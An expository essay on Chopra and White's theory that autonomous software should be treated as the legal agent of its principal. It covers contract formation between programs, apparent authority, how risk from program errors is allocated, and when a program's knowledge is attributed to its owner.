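# Laurence F. White and Samir Chopra's case for treating artificial agents as legal agents

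## The book, its authors and the ideas it starts from

*A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), by Samir Chopra and Laurence F. White, is a book about the legal position of computer programs that act for people and companies, such as software that sells goods on a website, processes credit card applications or trades shares. Chopra and White argue that when a program acts for someone with some independence, courts should treat it as that person's legal agent, as they would a human employee or broker, rather than as a mere tool. The program's acts would then count as the person's own if they fell within the authority the person had given it, but generally not otherwise.

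White and Chopra reject the mere-tool view, which treats a program as an instrument or means of communication, like a telephone, and everything it does as its operator's own act. Chopra gave two reasons for abandoning this view in a 2012 blog post, *Artificial Agents and the Law: Some Preliminary Considerations*. He argued that legal doctrine becomes less plausible the longer it keeps hammers and autonomous robots in the same category. He also thinks that, in practice, agency law would distribute the risks of automated contracting better and take away a company's excuse that no human read a customer's e-mail.

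Neither reason requires a program to have rights. White and Chopra discuss legal personhood, which would let an artificial agent hold rights and duties in its own name, only in a speculative last chapter. In a second post, *Artificial Agents and the Law: Legal Personhood in Good Time* (2012), Chopra wrote that they advocate starting with legal agency without personhood. The publisher describes them as "arguing for the legal personhood of an artificial agent", which misplaces the emphasis.

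### The authors and their earlier papers

According to Chopra's curriculum vitae of March 2011, he took a master's degree in computer science and then a doctorate in philosophy, joined the computer science department of Brooklyn College in New York in 2002, and moved to its philosophy department in January 2010. Much of his early research dealt with belief revision, the formal study of how a reasoner should change its beliefs when new information contradicts them. White is a lawyer and policymaker who specialises in technology and the regulation of financial markets. White listed the Financial Services Authority, then the United Kingdom's financial regulator, as an address on a 2004 paper, with a note that the views in the paper were not the regulator's.

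Chopra and White's *Artificial Agents* (2004) is the first of four papers that led to the book. It sets out five ways to explain how a program's contract can bind its principal (the contracting problem), and legal agency is the fourth. Chopra and White did not push for agency to be adopted soon. They expected the mere-tool doctrine to "survive for some time on grounds of convenience and justice", and thought that agency might replace it as programs became more sophisticated.

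In the next two papers, Chopra and White turned from what programs do to what they know. In *Attribution of Knowledge to Artificial Agents and Their Principals* (2005), they asked when a program can be said to know something and when its principal counts as knowing it too. In *Privacy and Artificial Agents, or, Is Google Reading My Email?* (2007), they applied the answer to e-mail scanning. They argued that a program's access to data can breach privacy even if no person has access, depending on what the program is able and empowered to do with the data.

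White and Chopra had earlier been cautious about legal agency, only listing it as an option, but in a long 2009 article for a University of Illinois law journal they recommended it. In the abstract, which the legal scholar Josh Blackman (2012) reprinted in a blog post on the book, they describe "granting artificial agents a limited form of legal agency" as the most satisfying solution to the contracting problem.

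The book gathers this work into five chapters: agency, contracts, knowledge, liability for harm, and personhood. The chapter on contracts is the Illinois article, and the chapter on knowledge takes up the questions of 2005 and 2007. The chapter on harm has no earlier counterpart among the joint papers that Chopra lists. White and Chopra also began a chapter on automated decisions in administrative law but cut it, as Chopra mentioned in the first part of his *Report on Concurring Opinions Symposium on Artificial Agents* (2012), a summary of an online debate about the book.

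Chopra defended the book under his own name in that debate and later in the magazine The Nation. Where those pieces go further than the book, the position should be credited to Chopra alone.

### Agency law in a hardware shop

Suppose the owner of a hardware shop hires a manager to run it and buy the stock. The owner is the principal, the manager is the agent, and a wholesaler who sells them paint is the third party. When the manager orders forty tins, the contract is between the owner and the wholesaler, so the manager neither owns the paint nor owes the price.

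All this depends on authority. The owner has told the manager to buy paint and tools, up to £5,000 an order, which gives the manager express actual authority. Nobody mentioned delivery, but buying stock normally involves arranging it, so the manager also has implied actual authority to do that. Within these limits, the agent's legal acts "become, in law, the acts of the principal", as Chopra and White write in their 2004 paper.

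Now suppose the owner privately cuts the limit to £1,000. The wholesaler, who has filled £4,000 orders from this manager for years, doesn't hear about the change and receives another £4,000 order. The manager no longer has actual authority to place it, but has apparent authority, which still binds the owner because the owner's own conduct led the wholesaler reasonably to believe that the manager had the power. Apparent authority must rest on something the principal said or did, so the manager's assurance alone would not create it. If the manager orders a speedboat in the shop's name from a dealer who has never dealt with the owner, the owner can refuse to pay, and the dealer can seek compensation only from the manager.

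In each of these cases somebody will lose money. Rasmusen (2004), writing on the economics of agency law, explains that when an agent takes a mistaken action, the damage has to fall on the principal, the agent or the third party, and the legal rule determines which.

Harm to strangers falls under a separate rule. If the manager drives the shop's van to collect stock and carelessly knocks down a cyclist, the owner must pay, even though the owner never authorised careless driving. Lawyers call this rule *respondeat superior*, "let the master answer", and Chopra relied on it in his essay for The Nation, *Computer Programs Are People, Too* (2014). The rule covers wrongs that an employee commits in the course of the job, so the owner is not liable under it for an accident the manager causes on holiday. An independent broker is also an agent, but a client is not usually liable for the broker's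 wrongs in the same way.

Chopra and White want courts to ask the same questions about a purchasing program as about a human manager, namely what the owner had authorized it to buy and what the owner had led the wholesaler to believe it could buy. Chopra acknowledged in *Programs as Agents, Persons, or just Programs?* (2014) that most legal systems require an agent to be a person. He replies that this was not always so, since slaves in Rome made contracts for their masters without being persons in Roman law. He and White are therefore proposing to change the law, or at least to extend it.

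### Artificial agents, autonomy and erratic behaviour

Computer scientists use the word "agent" more loosely than lawyers do. In *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, Seng and Tan (2021) critique the legal-agent theory using a textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. A person fits this definition, and so does a program that receives files and sends network packets, whether or not they work for anybody.

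In law, an agent acts on behalf of someone else, and Chopra and White included this idea in their 2004 definition of an artificial agent as a complex computational system that could represent a human being or a corporation, alone or together with other programs. The book's introduction, which Chopra reprinted in a 2012 post announcing the online symposium, uses the term more broadly, to include both a spelling checker and the trading system of a Wall Street brokerage. This breadth matters little, because no one makes contracts through a spelling checker. In *Rights for Autonomous Artificial Agents?* (2010), Chopra asked for legal agency only for "appropriately sophisticated programs".

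Chopra and White use an undemanding definition of autonomy, in which an act is autonomous if the principal doesn't know of that particular transaction when it takes place. They give eBay's bidding facility as an example of a program already moving in this direction. The buyer enters a maximum and goes away, and the software raises the bid step by step without the buyer choosing the individual bids. By 2009 they had added that an agent exercises discretion, in the sense that the principal might have decided differently if asked. They had also brought in programs that learn and adapt over time.

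Seng and Tan object that words like "discretion" and "intelligence" imply a comparison with human beings, and that existing programs have no true autonomy because they have no desires of their own. This objection fails at least against the 2004 definition, which concerns what the principal knows when the program acts. A program with no inner life could meet that definition.

Much of Chopra and White's case depends on distinguishing autonomy in this sense from unreliability, with which it is easily confused. In 1999 the Canadian legal scholar Ian Kerr conflated the two when he described a device as acting autonomously if it acts "in a manner unknown or unpredicted by the party employing" it. Kerr doubted that such a party could have assented to the resulting contracts. Chopra and White replied by separating "unknown" from "unpredicted". A good employee decides many things that the employer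 never hears of, yet acts predictably and within well-defined boundaries, and a program can do the same. Erratic behaviour, meaning conduct outside the bounds that anyone dealing with the program could reasonably expect, is what defeats the claim that the principal agreed to a deal.

Six years later, in 2010, Chopra seemed to retract part of this view. He wrote that autonomous programs work without supervision, learn, and can do things "that might not be anticipated by their creators or users". If autonomy is compatible with predictability, it is odd to introduce autonomous programs by saying they can surprise people.

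The two statements are consistent if one is about a single act and the other is about the range within which acts fall. Suppose the hardware shop now uses a purchasing program that haggles, and one night the program buys brushes at £2.15 each from a supplier in Leeds that neither the owner nor the programmer had heard of. Nobody anticipated that purchase, but it is the kind the program is meant to make, and the supplier can reasonably believe the owner would stand by it. The supplier could not reasonably believe that if the program paid £2,150 for a single brush. The test that Chopra and White proposed in 2004 depends on what the other party could reasonably believe about the principal's assent, so the programmer's surprise does not determine the result.

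This reconciliation depends on knowing the agent's boundaries, a requirement that the employee comparison tends to obscure. An employer knows roughly where a good employee's boundaries lie from training, custom and a shared sense of what would be absurd. But if a program keeps learning after its release, someone must have set its boundaries or tested for them, or there is no standard for judging its behaviour erratic. The 2004 paper dealt mostly with shopping websites, where the seller had set a narrow range of possible deals.

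### The intentional stance

Agency law describes agents as intending, knowing, understanding and agreeing, and an obvious objection is that programs do none of these things. Chopra and White answer with what the American philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means predicting a thing's behaviour by attributing aims and beliefs to it. A person playing against a chess program could in principle predict its next move from its circuits or its code, but it is far easier to suppose that the program wants to win, knows the rules and has noticed that its queen is in danger, and then work out what such a player would do. The stance is justified by the accuracy of its predictions, whatever is going on inside the machine. People already talk this way without any theory. The book's introduction gives the example of a shopper who says that the website "wants to know my shipping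 address".

Chopra and White rely on the objective theory of intention, a general rule of contract law under which a judge asks what a party's words and conduct would lead a reasonable person to believe, not what the party privately thought. A court does not examine the mind of a telephone clerk who takes an order. A sales program that e-mails the buyer the correct details and updates the seller's database has done everything a court would look for from the clerk, and Chopra and White think this is enough to attribute the relevant intentional states to the program. They "do not see how else courts could adjudicate on these matters". Proof of consciousness would be irrelevant, since companies make contracts without being conscious.

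The argument is strong on agreement but weaker on competence. In Anglo-American law an agent must be of sound mind, which means understanding the nature of the act. White and Chopra concede in the same paper that this doctrine would need adapting for programs without human-like intelligence, but they do not say how.

Others have reached similar conclusions. Sartor (2009) argued that software agents have cognitive states in the sense that the intentional stance allows. On Sartor's account, these states matter legally once users delegate choices to the software without reviewing them, although the software has no rights or duties. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, call the stance a practical necessity and attribute the conduct of AI systems to human principals.

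Chopra claims more for the stance than the legal argument needs. When the law professor Ken Anderson asked whether it was only a working method in the book or part of a broader claim about intentionality, Chopra answered that it was both. In the second part of his symposium report (2012), he wrote that he and White also wanted to turn "an investigative lens" on the understanding of intentionality in general. In the same report, he dismissed Ryan Calo's suggestion that the method was primitive anthropomorphism, calling it a misreading.

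Patrick S. O'Donnell, a commenter on the symposium, objected to the larger claim in *Legal Personhood for "Autonomous Artificial Agents"* (2012), a post on the Ratio Juris blog. He had ordered the book but not yet read it, so he was criticizing an approach rather than its detailed arguments. He held that consciousness, intentionality, autonomy and moral agency are concepts that belong to human life and, to a limited extent, the lives of other animals, which rules out extending them to machines even as metaphors. He thought people are tempted to extend them because a fashionable picture of the mind has already reduced thinking to running programs. He accepted that the new technology might call for a fairly new legal vocabulary, but he objected to importing the old one.

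Chopra had replied to O'Donnell's earlier comments, and O'Donnell quoted the reply in his post. Chopra suggested that their fundamental disagreement might lie in his own refusal to treat human intentionality and morality as "some sort of singularity in the natural order" that only carbon-based beings can attain. O'Donnell agreed that this was where they differed.

Chopra's answer does little more than name the dispute about minds. He also concedes too much about the law, because he did not need to win the argument about carbon. Judges already say that a company knew of a defect or intended to deceive, though nobody supposes that the company has a mental life. That practice is hard to reconcile with a ban on extending such terms metaphorically. O'Donnell's best reply would be that what a company knows is shorthand for what the people in it know, whereas a program may choose a supplier without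 anyone knowing anything about the choice. Seng and Tan make a related point, that companies and ships have people behind them. But an owner put the purchasing program to work, and agency law exists to determine when that owner must answer for a decision somebody else made.

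## How a program's contract comes to bind its principal

Suppose a photographer tells a buying program to find a particular second-hand lens and pay no more than 500 dollars for it. A camera dealer has one in stock and uses a selling program that may accept any price of 430 dollars or more. Overnight, while the photographer and the dealer are asleep, the two programs negotiate and agree on 460 dollars. Early the next morning, another customer e-mails the dealer an offer of 550 dollars for the same lens, and the dealer wants to know whether it is still for sale.

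Most people would say that the photographer has already bought the lens, but the usual account of contracts makes this hard to explain. The Durham legal scholars Allen and Widdison (1996) start from a standard list of four requirements in *Can Computers Make Contracts?* A contract needs two separate parties, agreement between them on the terms, an intention that the agreement should have legal force, and consideration, meaning that each side gives or promises something of value. The dealer promises a lens and the photographer promises money, so there is consideration, but the other three requirements cause trouble. The programs did all the bargaining, but a program is not a legal person and so cannot be a party. The photographer and the dealer can be parties, but neither knew the price or had heard of the other, so it is hard to say that they agreed on 460 dollars or meant this deal to bind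 them. Chopra and White call this the contracting problem.

Allen and Widdison looked for the missing intention in a similar case, in which a seller's computer prices widgets by a formula it developed itself and the seller never hears of the sale. The intention might be the computer's, but the computer is not a party to the contract, and the seller, who is, knows nothing about the sale. The program might embody the seller's intention, but that is hard to believe if it has rewritten its own instructions since the seller last looked at it. Traders had until then avoided the question by signing "interchange agreements" before their computers began to deal with each other, but Allen and Widdison expected it to become pressing once programs traded with strangers on the internet.

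The book's table of contents shows a similar division, with separate discussions of closed and open systems. In a closed system, people fix the terms in advance, as on a shopping website with set prices, while in an open system the programs settle the terms. *Spirits in a Material World* (Kerr, 1999) gives the example of Kasbah, an early experimental marketplace for software agents. Its users had to accept preset rules, and its designers limited the programs to very simple haggling so that people would trust them. Kerr expected later programs to roam the internet and meet others that had never accepted the same rules. The lens sale belongs to this open kind and is a harder test of the five solutions Chopra and White considered in 2004.

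### The program as a mere tool

On the mere-tool view, the photographer offered 460 dollars through the program, as if by telephone, and the dealer accepted the same way. The contract is between the two of them, so the dealer must turn down the 550 dollars.

One advantage of this view, as Allen and Widdison point out, is that it requires no change to contract law. It also seems fair, since the operator chose to involve a machine, and it gives operators a strong incentive to program and supervise their machines properly. It protects third parties especially well, because the dealer does not have to find out what the photographer told the buying program, which the dealer could not check anyway.

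The view also does not require pretending that the operator sent each message. Kerr compares the operator to someone who signs a contract without reading it. Courts normally hold the signer to the terms because other people rely on signatures, and people also rely on a bargaining program's messages. The comparison is imperfect because someone who signs an unread contract at least knows there is a contract.

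Chopra and White object that the mere-tool view binds the principal too often, though they accept that it looks like common sense. Under this view, the principal is responsible for everything the program does, including its mistakes, whereas an employer can disown a human agent's unauthorised deals. They think the view will become less realistic as programs grow more autonomous, and that it would be unjust and inefficient to hold the principal liable for a program's erratic behaviour. They also argue that a program stops being a means of communication once the recipient can no longer reasonably believe that a message came from the principal.

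If a customer pays for one drink and a vending machine delivers two, the customer can't claim that the owner has decided to halve the price. Allen and Widdison use this example to argue that the other party is sometimes better placed than the operator to prevent the loss, because the other party can see that something has gone wrong. Kerr imagines a buyer who accepts a program's offer knowing that its principal would never have made it. The law of mistake might protect the principal if a human intermediary had made the offer. But Kerr argues that if the law counts the offer as the principal's own, the principal can't plead mistake.

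Kerr's last step is doubtful. A dealer who types 46 dollars instead of 460 in an e-mail has used a mere tool, and a court can still refuse to let a customer who noticed the slip enforce the price. Chopra and White concede that courts could add a reasonableness requirement to the mere-tool view. The view would then no longer hold operators to absurd bargains, and the case against it would be weaker. The objection that artificial agents, unlike telephones, choose prices would remain, as would an economic argument about incentives, which Chopra emphasised when the legal scholar Andrea Matwyshyn questioned the book's chapter on contracts.

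### Standing offers and outward appearances

Two other solutions also give the program no legal standing, but they base the principal's agreement on something the principal did beforehand. Chopra and White call these two and the mere-tool view "tweaks" to existing law.

One explanation is the unilateral offer, a promise to anyone who does a stated thing. When someone offers a reward for a lost dog, for example, the finder accepts the offer by finding the dog. Allen and Widdison suggest that a seller who makes a computer available could be promising to supply whatever people order from it. This works well in closed systems. The owner of a vending machine doesn't know about each sale, but has set the price and intends to sell at it. Kerr thinks the explanation fails when machines begin to generate agreements themselves, because the owner can't have intended terms that the machine worked out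 later.

Chopra and White think the doctrine can go further, and suggest that courts could read a condition of reasonableness into the offer. The dealer would then be promising to honour any deal a buyer could reasonably believe the dealer would accept. A price of 460 dollars for the lens would meet the condition, but 46 cents would not.

But a standing offer explains only the dealer's side of the lens sale. Someone must also accept the offer, and the photographer is asleep. If the buying program accepts for the photographer, the court still needs a rule that attributes the program's act to the photographer.

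The other solution uses the objective theory of intention, under which courts judge agreement by outward conduct. In the 1871 English case *Smith v Hughes*, which Kerr quotes, the judge asked whether a man "so conducts himself that a reasonable man would believe" he was assenting. Kerr's doubt about assent comes from this wording, which requires the conduct to be the man's own. A principal whose program makes an offer by itself has done nothing that looks like agreeing to it.

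Chopra and White reply that operating the program can be enough, except when it behaves erratically. Ordinary purchases will sometimes be hard to distinguish from erratic ones. Kerr describes a factory's purchasing program that must keep up supplies, save warehouse space and favour certain suppliers. He expects that such a program will occasionally make decisions that are "perfectly logical though completely unintended". On Chopra and White's test, a court would ask whether the supplier could reasonably have believed that the factory would stand by the order, however logical the program's decision was.

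The test becomes stranger when there is a program on each side. Kerr asks how a program can be said to rely on an agreement that no human knows about. The best answer uses Chopra and White's wording of the theory, under which the other party must have "had reason to believe" in the agreement. The sleeping dealer believed nothing about the photographer, but anyone who read the programs' messages would have had reason to think there was a deal. A court could decide the case on that basis, although it would be judging the beliefs of an imaginary reader.

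Chopra and White doubt that either doctrine is the right way to attribute a program's acts to its principal. When the intermediary is human, agency law attributes the intermediary's acts to the principal.

### The program as a legal agent

Under Chopra and White's agency solution, a contract the program makes within its authority is its principal's contract. They define the program's authority as the range of contracts it has both permission and the means to make. Access to the photographer's bank account would therefore not give the buying program authority to empty it.

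By giving the instruction, the photographer authorises the program to buy the lens for up to 500 dollars and to do whatever such a purchase normally requires, like supplying a delivery address. The dealer authorises the selling program to sell for 430 dollars or more. The buying program's offer of 460 dollars is within its authority, so it counts as the photographer's offer. The selling program's acceptance is also within its authority, so it counts as the dealer's acceptance. This forms a contract between the photographer and the dealer for 460 dollars. Neither had to know the price, because each had approved a range and let a program choose within it. The programs have no obligations or property of their own. The dealer can't sell the lens to the other customer without breaking the contract.

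If the programs had settled on 540 dollars, the buying program would have gone beyond its actual authority, and the photographer would have had to pay only if the program had apparent authority to spend that much.

The photographer might still want the lens at that price. Kerr suggests applying the rule of ratification, which lets a principal adopt an unauthorised deal afterwards, as if it had been authorised from the start. The rule applies only if the third party knew that the agent was acting for someone else. If the program had appeared to be a human buyer with no principal, the photographer could not ratify the purchase. Kerr sees this as a useful incentive for people to disclose that they are trading through a program.

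Kerr had recommended a limited form of the agency solution in 1999, five years before White and Chopra's 2004 paper. He wanted to borrow only the rules about principals and third parties, and to leave out the duties an agent owes its principal, because a program can't owe duties. He also thought a legislature would have to declare programs to be agents for this purpose, since agency law applies only to legal persons.

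Kerr also saw that implied authority would be difficult to define. For example, it is unclear whether a program authorized to buy shares may also borrow the money to pay for them, or when a program may pass part of its task to another program. For human agents, courts can often look to the customs of a trade. There may be no such custom for a program that learns its own way of doing business, so its principal would be wise to spell out more limits on its authority than an employer normally does.

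### Making the program a legal person

The most radical solution would make the program a legal person as well as an agent. The contract would still be between the photographer and the dealer, with the program acting as an intermediary, just as a human broker does. The advantage, according to Chopra and White, is that a third party could sue the program if it exceeded its authority, as they can sue a human agent who falsely claims to have authority.

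They consider this a small gain, because people seldom rely on that right, and they see several difficulties. It is unclear what the person would be, since many copies of a program working together could count as one person or as many. Kerr adds that a program may change itself until its own user no longer recognises it. A program would also need assets to pay a judgment, though Chopra and White suggest it might earn some by working.

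A public register could identify each program. Kerr describes the lawyer Curtis Karnow's proposal for a "Turing Registry", which would certify programs and charge higher insurance premiums for more intelligent ones. Allen and Widdison doubted that any register would be worth its cost. Registering a company brings limited liability and lets the business outlive its founders, but registering a program would only make its contracts more certain. Traders could get that certainty more cheaply by signing an agreement with each other before their programs began to deal.

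Chopra and White conclude that the contracting problem does not justify making programs legal persons. The publisher is therefore wrong to say that the book argues for personhood, which it treats as possible but does not recommend. Chopra complained of a similar confusion during the 2012 online symposium, when most of the early contributors wrote about the last chapter and ignored the chapters on contracts and knowledge. He quoted the book's introduction, which concludes only that the conditions for personhood "could, in principle, be met by artificial agents in the right circumstances".

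Chopra thought that the law could already treat programs as persons for contracting, but that agency alone would produce the same results with a smaller change. *The Law of Artificial Agents*, his web page about the book he wrote with White, describes its theory as one of legal agency "with or without legal personality". Misreading the theory as requiring personhood is somewhat understandable, since Chopra and White ended their 2004 paper by predicting a society in which artificial agents held so much power that denying them personhood would achieve nothing.

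### Objections from existing law

The most obvious objection to the agency solution is that a program is not a person. In the United States, this objection has considerable authority because it is supported by the third Restatement of Agency, published by the American Law Institute in 2006. Restatements are summaries of the common law that courts often follow, although they do not have to. Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, quotes the third Restatement, under which software is "not capable of acting as a principal or an agent". The Restatement requires principals and agents to be persons, meaning that they can hold rights and owe duties. It classes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", which is the mere-tool view.

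The Restatement qualifies this classification with the words "at present", and Powell argues that it was written with only simple automated programs in mind. Powell would keep the rule that agents must be persons and recognise autonomous systems as persons, whereas Chopra and White would drop the rule.

Chopra and White rely on Roman slaves who contracted for their masters as a precedent for agency without personhood. Kerr's account of the Roman rules shows how this arrangement could go wrong. A slave's contract bound the third party, but it bound the master only if he had authorised it beforehand. A dishonest master could therefore send out a slave without authority, keep the good bargains and disown the bad ones. Kerr found no evidence that this was common, and Roman lawyers eventually added exceptions to protect the parties. Modern agency law deals with the problem partly through apparent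 authority. Chopra has also acknowledged that agency without personhood might make people uncomfortable, perhaps enough that they would prefer full personhood for programs.

The precedent of Roman slaves shows that a legal system can have agents who are not legal persons. But the slaves were human beings who understood the bargains they made, so the precedent doesn't show that something without understanding can be an agent.

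Another objection is that programs lack the intelligence to consent or to exchange promises. Chopra and White answer it with the objective theory. Kerr replies more simply that the promise belongs to the principal. The photographer promises to pay for the lens, and the program only has to communicate this promise. For the same reason, English and Canadian law lets children act as agents in contracts that they couldn't make for themselves. Kerr's reply works best when the principal has approved the particular deal. If the program chose the terms, the principal's consent has to come from the authority given beforehand, and the objector may ask how broad that authority can be before it no longer counts as consent to anything in particular.

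In some countries an agent must also have a contract with its principal, which a program can't make. Chopra and White reply that Anglo-American law has no such rule, and that the principal need only be willing to let the agent bind them. Countries that do have the rule would need to change it or consider making programs persons. The reply is incomplete for the United States, because the Restatement's definition of agency, which Powell also quotes, requires the agent to agree to act, even if there is no contract. The English textbook on which Kerr relies helps the proposal more, because it suggests that the agent may not need to have agreed, or even to have known of its authority, when only the principal and the third party are in dispute.

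The last objection is that an agent must be of sound mind, and Chopra and White concede that the law would have to change. Courts could instead ask whether the program reliably keeps to the kinds of deal its principal has authorised. That test would protect the photographer and the dealer, neither of whom needs the program to understand what a lens is. It would also require evidence of the program's behaviour in past use or testing, whereas courts normally presume that a human agent is of sound mind.

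## What the principal must answer for: losses, knowledge and harm

If a program follows its instructions, its principal ends up with a contract under any of the five solutions. The solutions differ when the program makes a deal the principal did not want.

Suppose a dealer in used workshop machines runs a program that may sell a lathe for no less than 900 dollars, and the dealer keeps this minimum private. The program sells one lathe for 850 dollars to a buyer who cannot know the minimum, and another for 9 dollars. It also sells a five-year repair contract, which the dealer has never offered. The results below follow from the consequences Chopra and White listed for each solution in 2004. The buyer can sue the dealer on any deal that is binding.

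| Solution | Lathe at 850 dollars | Lathe at 9 dollars | Repair contract | Whom the buyer can sue if the deal is not binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mere tool | Binding | Binding | Binding | Does not arise |
| Unilateral offer | Binding | Not binding | Binding if a buyer could reasonably think the dealer would agree | Nobody on the contract |
| Objective theory | Binding | Not binding | Binding if a buyer could reasonably think the dealer had agreed | Nobody on the contract |
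| Legal agent | Binding | Not binding | Binding if the dealer's own conduct suggested that the program could sell repairs | Not the program, but possibly its designer |
| Legal agent and legal person | Binding | Not binding | Same as for a legal agent | The program |

The agency rule makes the dealer responsible for the 850-dollar sale, even though the dealer had forbidden sales below 900 dollars and the program therefore had no actual authority to make it. By putting the program in charge of sales, the dealer led buyers to believe that it could agree to ordinary prices, and 850 dollars is an ordinary price for the lathe. The same rule frees the dealer from the 9-dollar sale, because no buyer could reasonably believe that the program had authority to sell a lathe at that price. On a strict mere-tool view, the dealer would have to sell the lathe for 9 dollars, although a court could avoid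 that result by adding a reasonableness requirement.

The repair contract is a harder case because the buyer cannot rely on the program's assurance that the dealer does repairs. Apparent authority has to come from the dealer. A website headed "sales and service" would probably be enough, but a plain list of machines probably would not. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* includes an easier hypothetical case, in which an agent that handles messages for an insurance claims adjuster sends out a binding settlement. Settling claims is an adjuster's job, so a claimant would have good reason to think the insurer had authorized it.

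Most of these results depend on what a buyer could reasonably believe, whichever solution a court adopts. Applying agency law therefore changes fewer outcomes than its prominence in the debate suggests.

### When nobody can sue the program

A buyer can sue a human salesperson who lacked authority, because the law treats anyone who claims to act for someone else as promising that they have the authority. A program without legal personality cannot make that promise. Chopra and White think the buyer loses little as a result, since such lawsuits are rare.

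That inference is doubtful. Lawsuits may be rare because the threat of having to pay keeps human agents within their authority, and the threat has no such effect on a program. Personhood would also not help the buyer of the 9-dollar lathe, who could hardly complain of being misled about the program's authority.

Seng and Tan consider who might pay in the program's place. Suing its owner would make the owner both principal and agent, and suing its developer would make software developers the agents of people they had never met. Chopra and White suggest that the buyer might instead sue the designer under product liability laws. But those laws mainly cover injury and property damage, and the buyer has lost only the benefit of a bargain.

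The dealer has a better way to recover money from the designer. Chopra and White point out that a principal may have a contract with the designer. The dealer could use such a contract to recover the 50 dollars lost on the first lathe if a defect caused the program to ignore the floor, but the software licence will often limit what the designer has to pay.

### Whether agency puts losses in the right place

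In 2004 Chopra and White treated the efficient allocation of risk as a difficult question outside the scope of their paper. By 2009, in the abstract that Blackman reprinted, they were recommending agency on economic grounds too, and they mentioned the "better liability protection" it would give principals. Protecting principals is not efficient in itself, because any loss a principal escapes falls on somebody else. In the economic analysis of law, an efficient rule generally places a loss on whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost.

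The book's argument depends on distinguishing three kinds of error, which Seng and Tan summarise. In a specification error, the program correctly follows rules that its principal got wrong, as when the dealer types 90 dollars instead of 900. In an induction error, a program with some discretion generalises from deals its principal would accept to one its principal would reject. For example, it might learn that the dealer gives regular customers a discount and start giving it to everyone. In a malfunction error, a software or hardware fault stops the principal's correct rules from producing the intended result.

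Chopra and White apply these classes to eBay's automatic bidding. The bidder is the principal, the seller is the third party, and eBay runs the program. They argue that if the program were treated as an agent, the bidder would bear losses from specification errors, having chosen the instructions. Losses from induction errors and malfunctions would fall at first on the bidder or the seller, who could then recover from eBay because it has the most control over the program. They say that if the program were treated as a mere tool, the bidder would be primarily liable for all three kinds of loss.

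Seng and Tan reply that this comparison assumes there is only one program. They would count three instruments in the auction, one each for the bidder, the seller and eBay. The bidder and the seller would then answer for their own specification and induction errors, and eBay would answer for malfunctions because it developed and operates the whole system. They conclude that the mere-tool view can also put the risk on eBay.

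Their reply works for malfunctions but not for induction errors. Their examples are all human mistakes in giving instructions: a seller describes an item wrongly or forgets to restrict where it can be sold, or a bidder enters the wrong maximum or picks the wrong auctioneer. If eBay's program draws a bad inference from good instructions, eBay is better placed than the bidder to find and fix the problem. Chopra and White's allocation is more sensible here, but its legal basis is questionable because they rely on *respondeat superior*, which concerns employees' wrongs, and an unwise bid is not usually a wrong in that sense.

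The classes are also hard to apply without good records. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) gives the example of a shopping bot that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. The customer may have typed the wrong number, the bot may have inferred from an earlier office order that the customer buys in bulk, or a fault may have sent the same order 100 times. The shop sees only an order for 100 mugs, which is not absurd, so the customer would probably have to pay the shop first and then try to recover the money from the company that supplied the bot, which has the logs. Seng and Tan raise a similar objection to agency, that deciding whether a program exceeded its authority may take as much technical evidence as deciding whether its owner was careless.

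Scholz (2017), in *Algorithmic Contracts*, explains that principals usually answer for their agents' mistakes because they took that risk by choosing to use an agent. Scholz favours an agency approach to contracts, but warns that "when nobody is responsible for managing the risk, the risk continues unabated", citing the sudden market plunges known as flash crashes as an example. A dealer who can disown every absurd sale has less reason to test the program. A human buyer can easily notice that 9 dollars is a mistake, but if the buyer also uses a program, there may be no one to notice.

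The dealer can easily enforce a price floor by having the program's sales system reject any price below 900 dollars, whereas an employer cannot make it impossible for a shop manager to sign a bad contract. For such limits, holding the dealer to every sale may be the more efficient rule, because it gives the dealer a reason to take a precaution that takes almost no effort. The case for agency is stronger when the principal cannot write the limit down in advance, such as when a program has to judge whether a supplier is trustworthy.

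Even then, the comparison with employees is imperfect. Agency works fairly well between people partly because principals can reward their agents, watch them, and dismiss or sue them. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on AI agents. If so, legal rules have to influence the people who build and deploy the agents, and how efficient a rule is will depend on what those people can cheaply test or prevent.

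### When a program knows something

Responsibility often depends on what someone knew as well as what they did. A dealer who knowingly sells a lathe with a cracked safety guard is in a worse legal position than one who doesn't know about the crack. If only the dealer's program received the inspection report, a court needs some way to decide whether the dealer knew.

Chopra and White start from the way people ordinarily talk about knowledge. When a passer-by asks a man whether he knows the time, he says yes while reaching for his phone. He counts as knowing the time because he can easily get the information and use it. From such cases they derive four conditions, which Chopra reprinted from the book in *Artificial Agents and Knowledge as Tractably Accessible, Usable Information*. They apply them to the statement that Amazon's website knows a customer's shipping address. A program knows something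 if and only if it meets all four:

- **The information is true.** The website does not know the address if the customer gave a wrong one.
- **The program has ready access to it.** The address must be somewhere the website can quickly find it, not recoverable only through an impossibly long computation.
- **The program can use it to do its job.** The website can use the address to get books to the customer.
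- **The program got it through a reliable process.** The website's form must have worked properly and passed the address to the database uncorrupted. An address that landed there by accident would not count.

The conditions are not entirely precise, because "ready access" is a matter of degree. Chopra and White accept that what counts as knowledge will depend on how strictly a court applies that requirement.

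Under agency law, a principal is generally treated as knowing what an agent learns in the course of its work, if it matters to that work. In The Nation, Chopra gives the example of a doctor who knows that a patient is ill and does not treat him, which makes the hospital liable. If the dealer's program received the inspection report and could use it in describing the lathe, the dealer would be treated as knowing about the cracked guard, even if the dealer had not read the report. Chopra explains this by *respondeat superior*, but lawyers usually treat the attribution of knowledge as a separate rule.

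Chopra and White note limits to this rule in *Artificial Agents, Knowledge Attribution, and Privacy Violations*, another excerpt from the book. A duty of confidentiality can stop an agent's knowledge from passing to its principal, and medical privacy rules can prevent a court from pooling what different parts of a company know and treating the company as knowing all of it.

### The e-mail that no human read

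Google once answered complaints about scanning Gmail messages by saying that no humans were reading them. Chopra calls this the "Google defense" and says the government has used the same reasoning. In 1995 federal prosecutors investigating hackers obtained an order to inspect e-mail on Harvard University's network, and the US attorney said that users' privacy was intact because programs had done the scanning. According to Chopra, the National Security Agency gave a similar reassurance in 2013.

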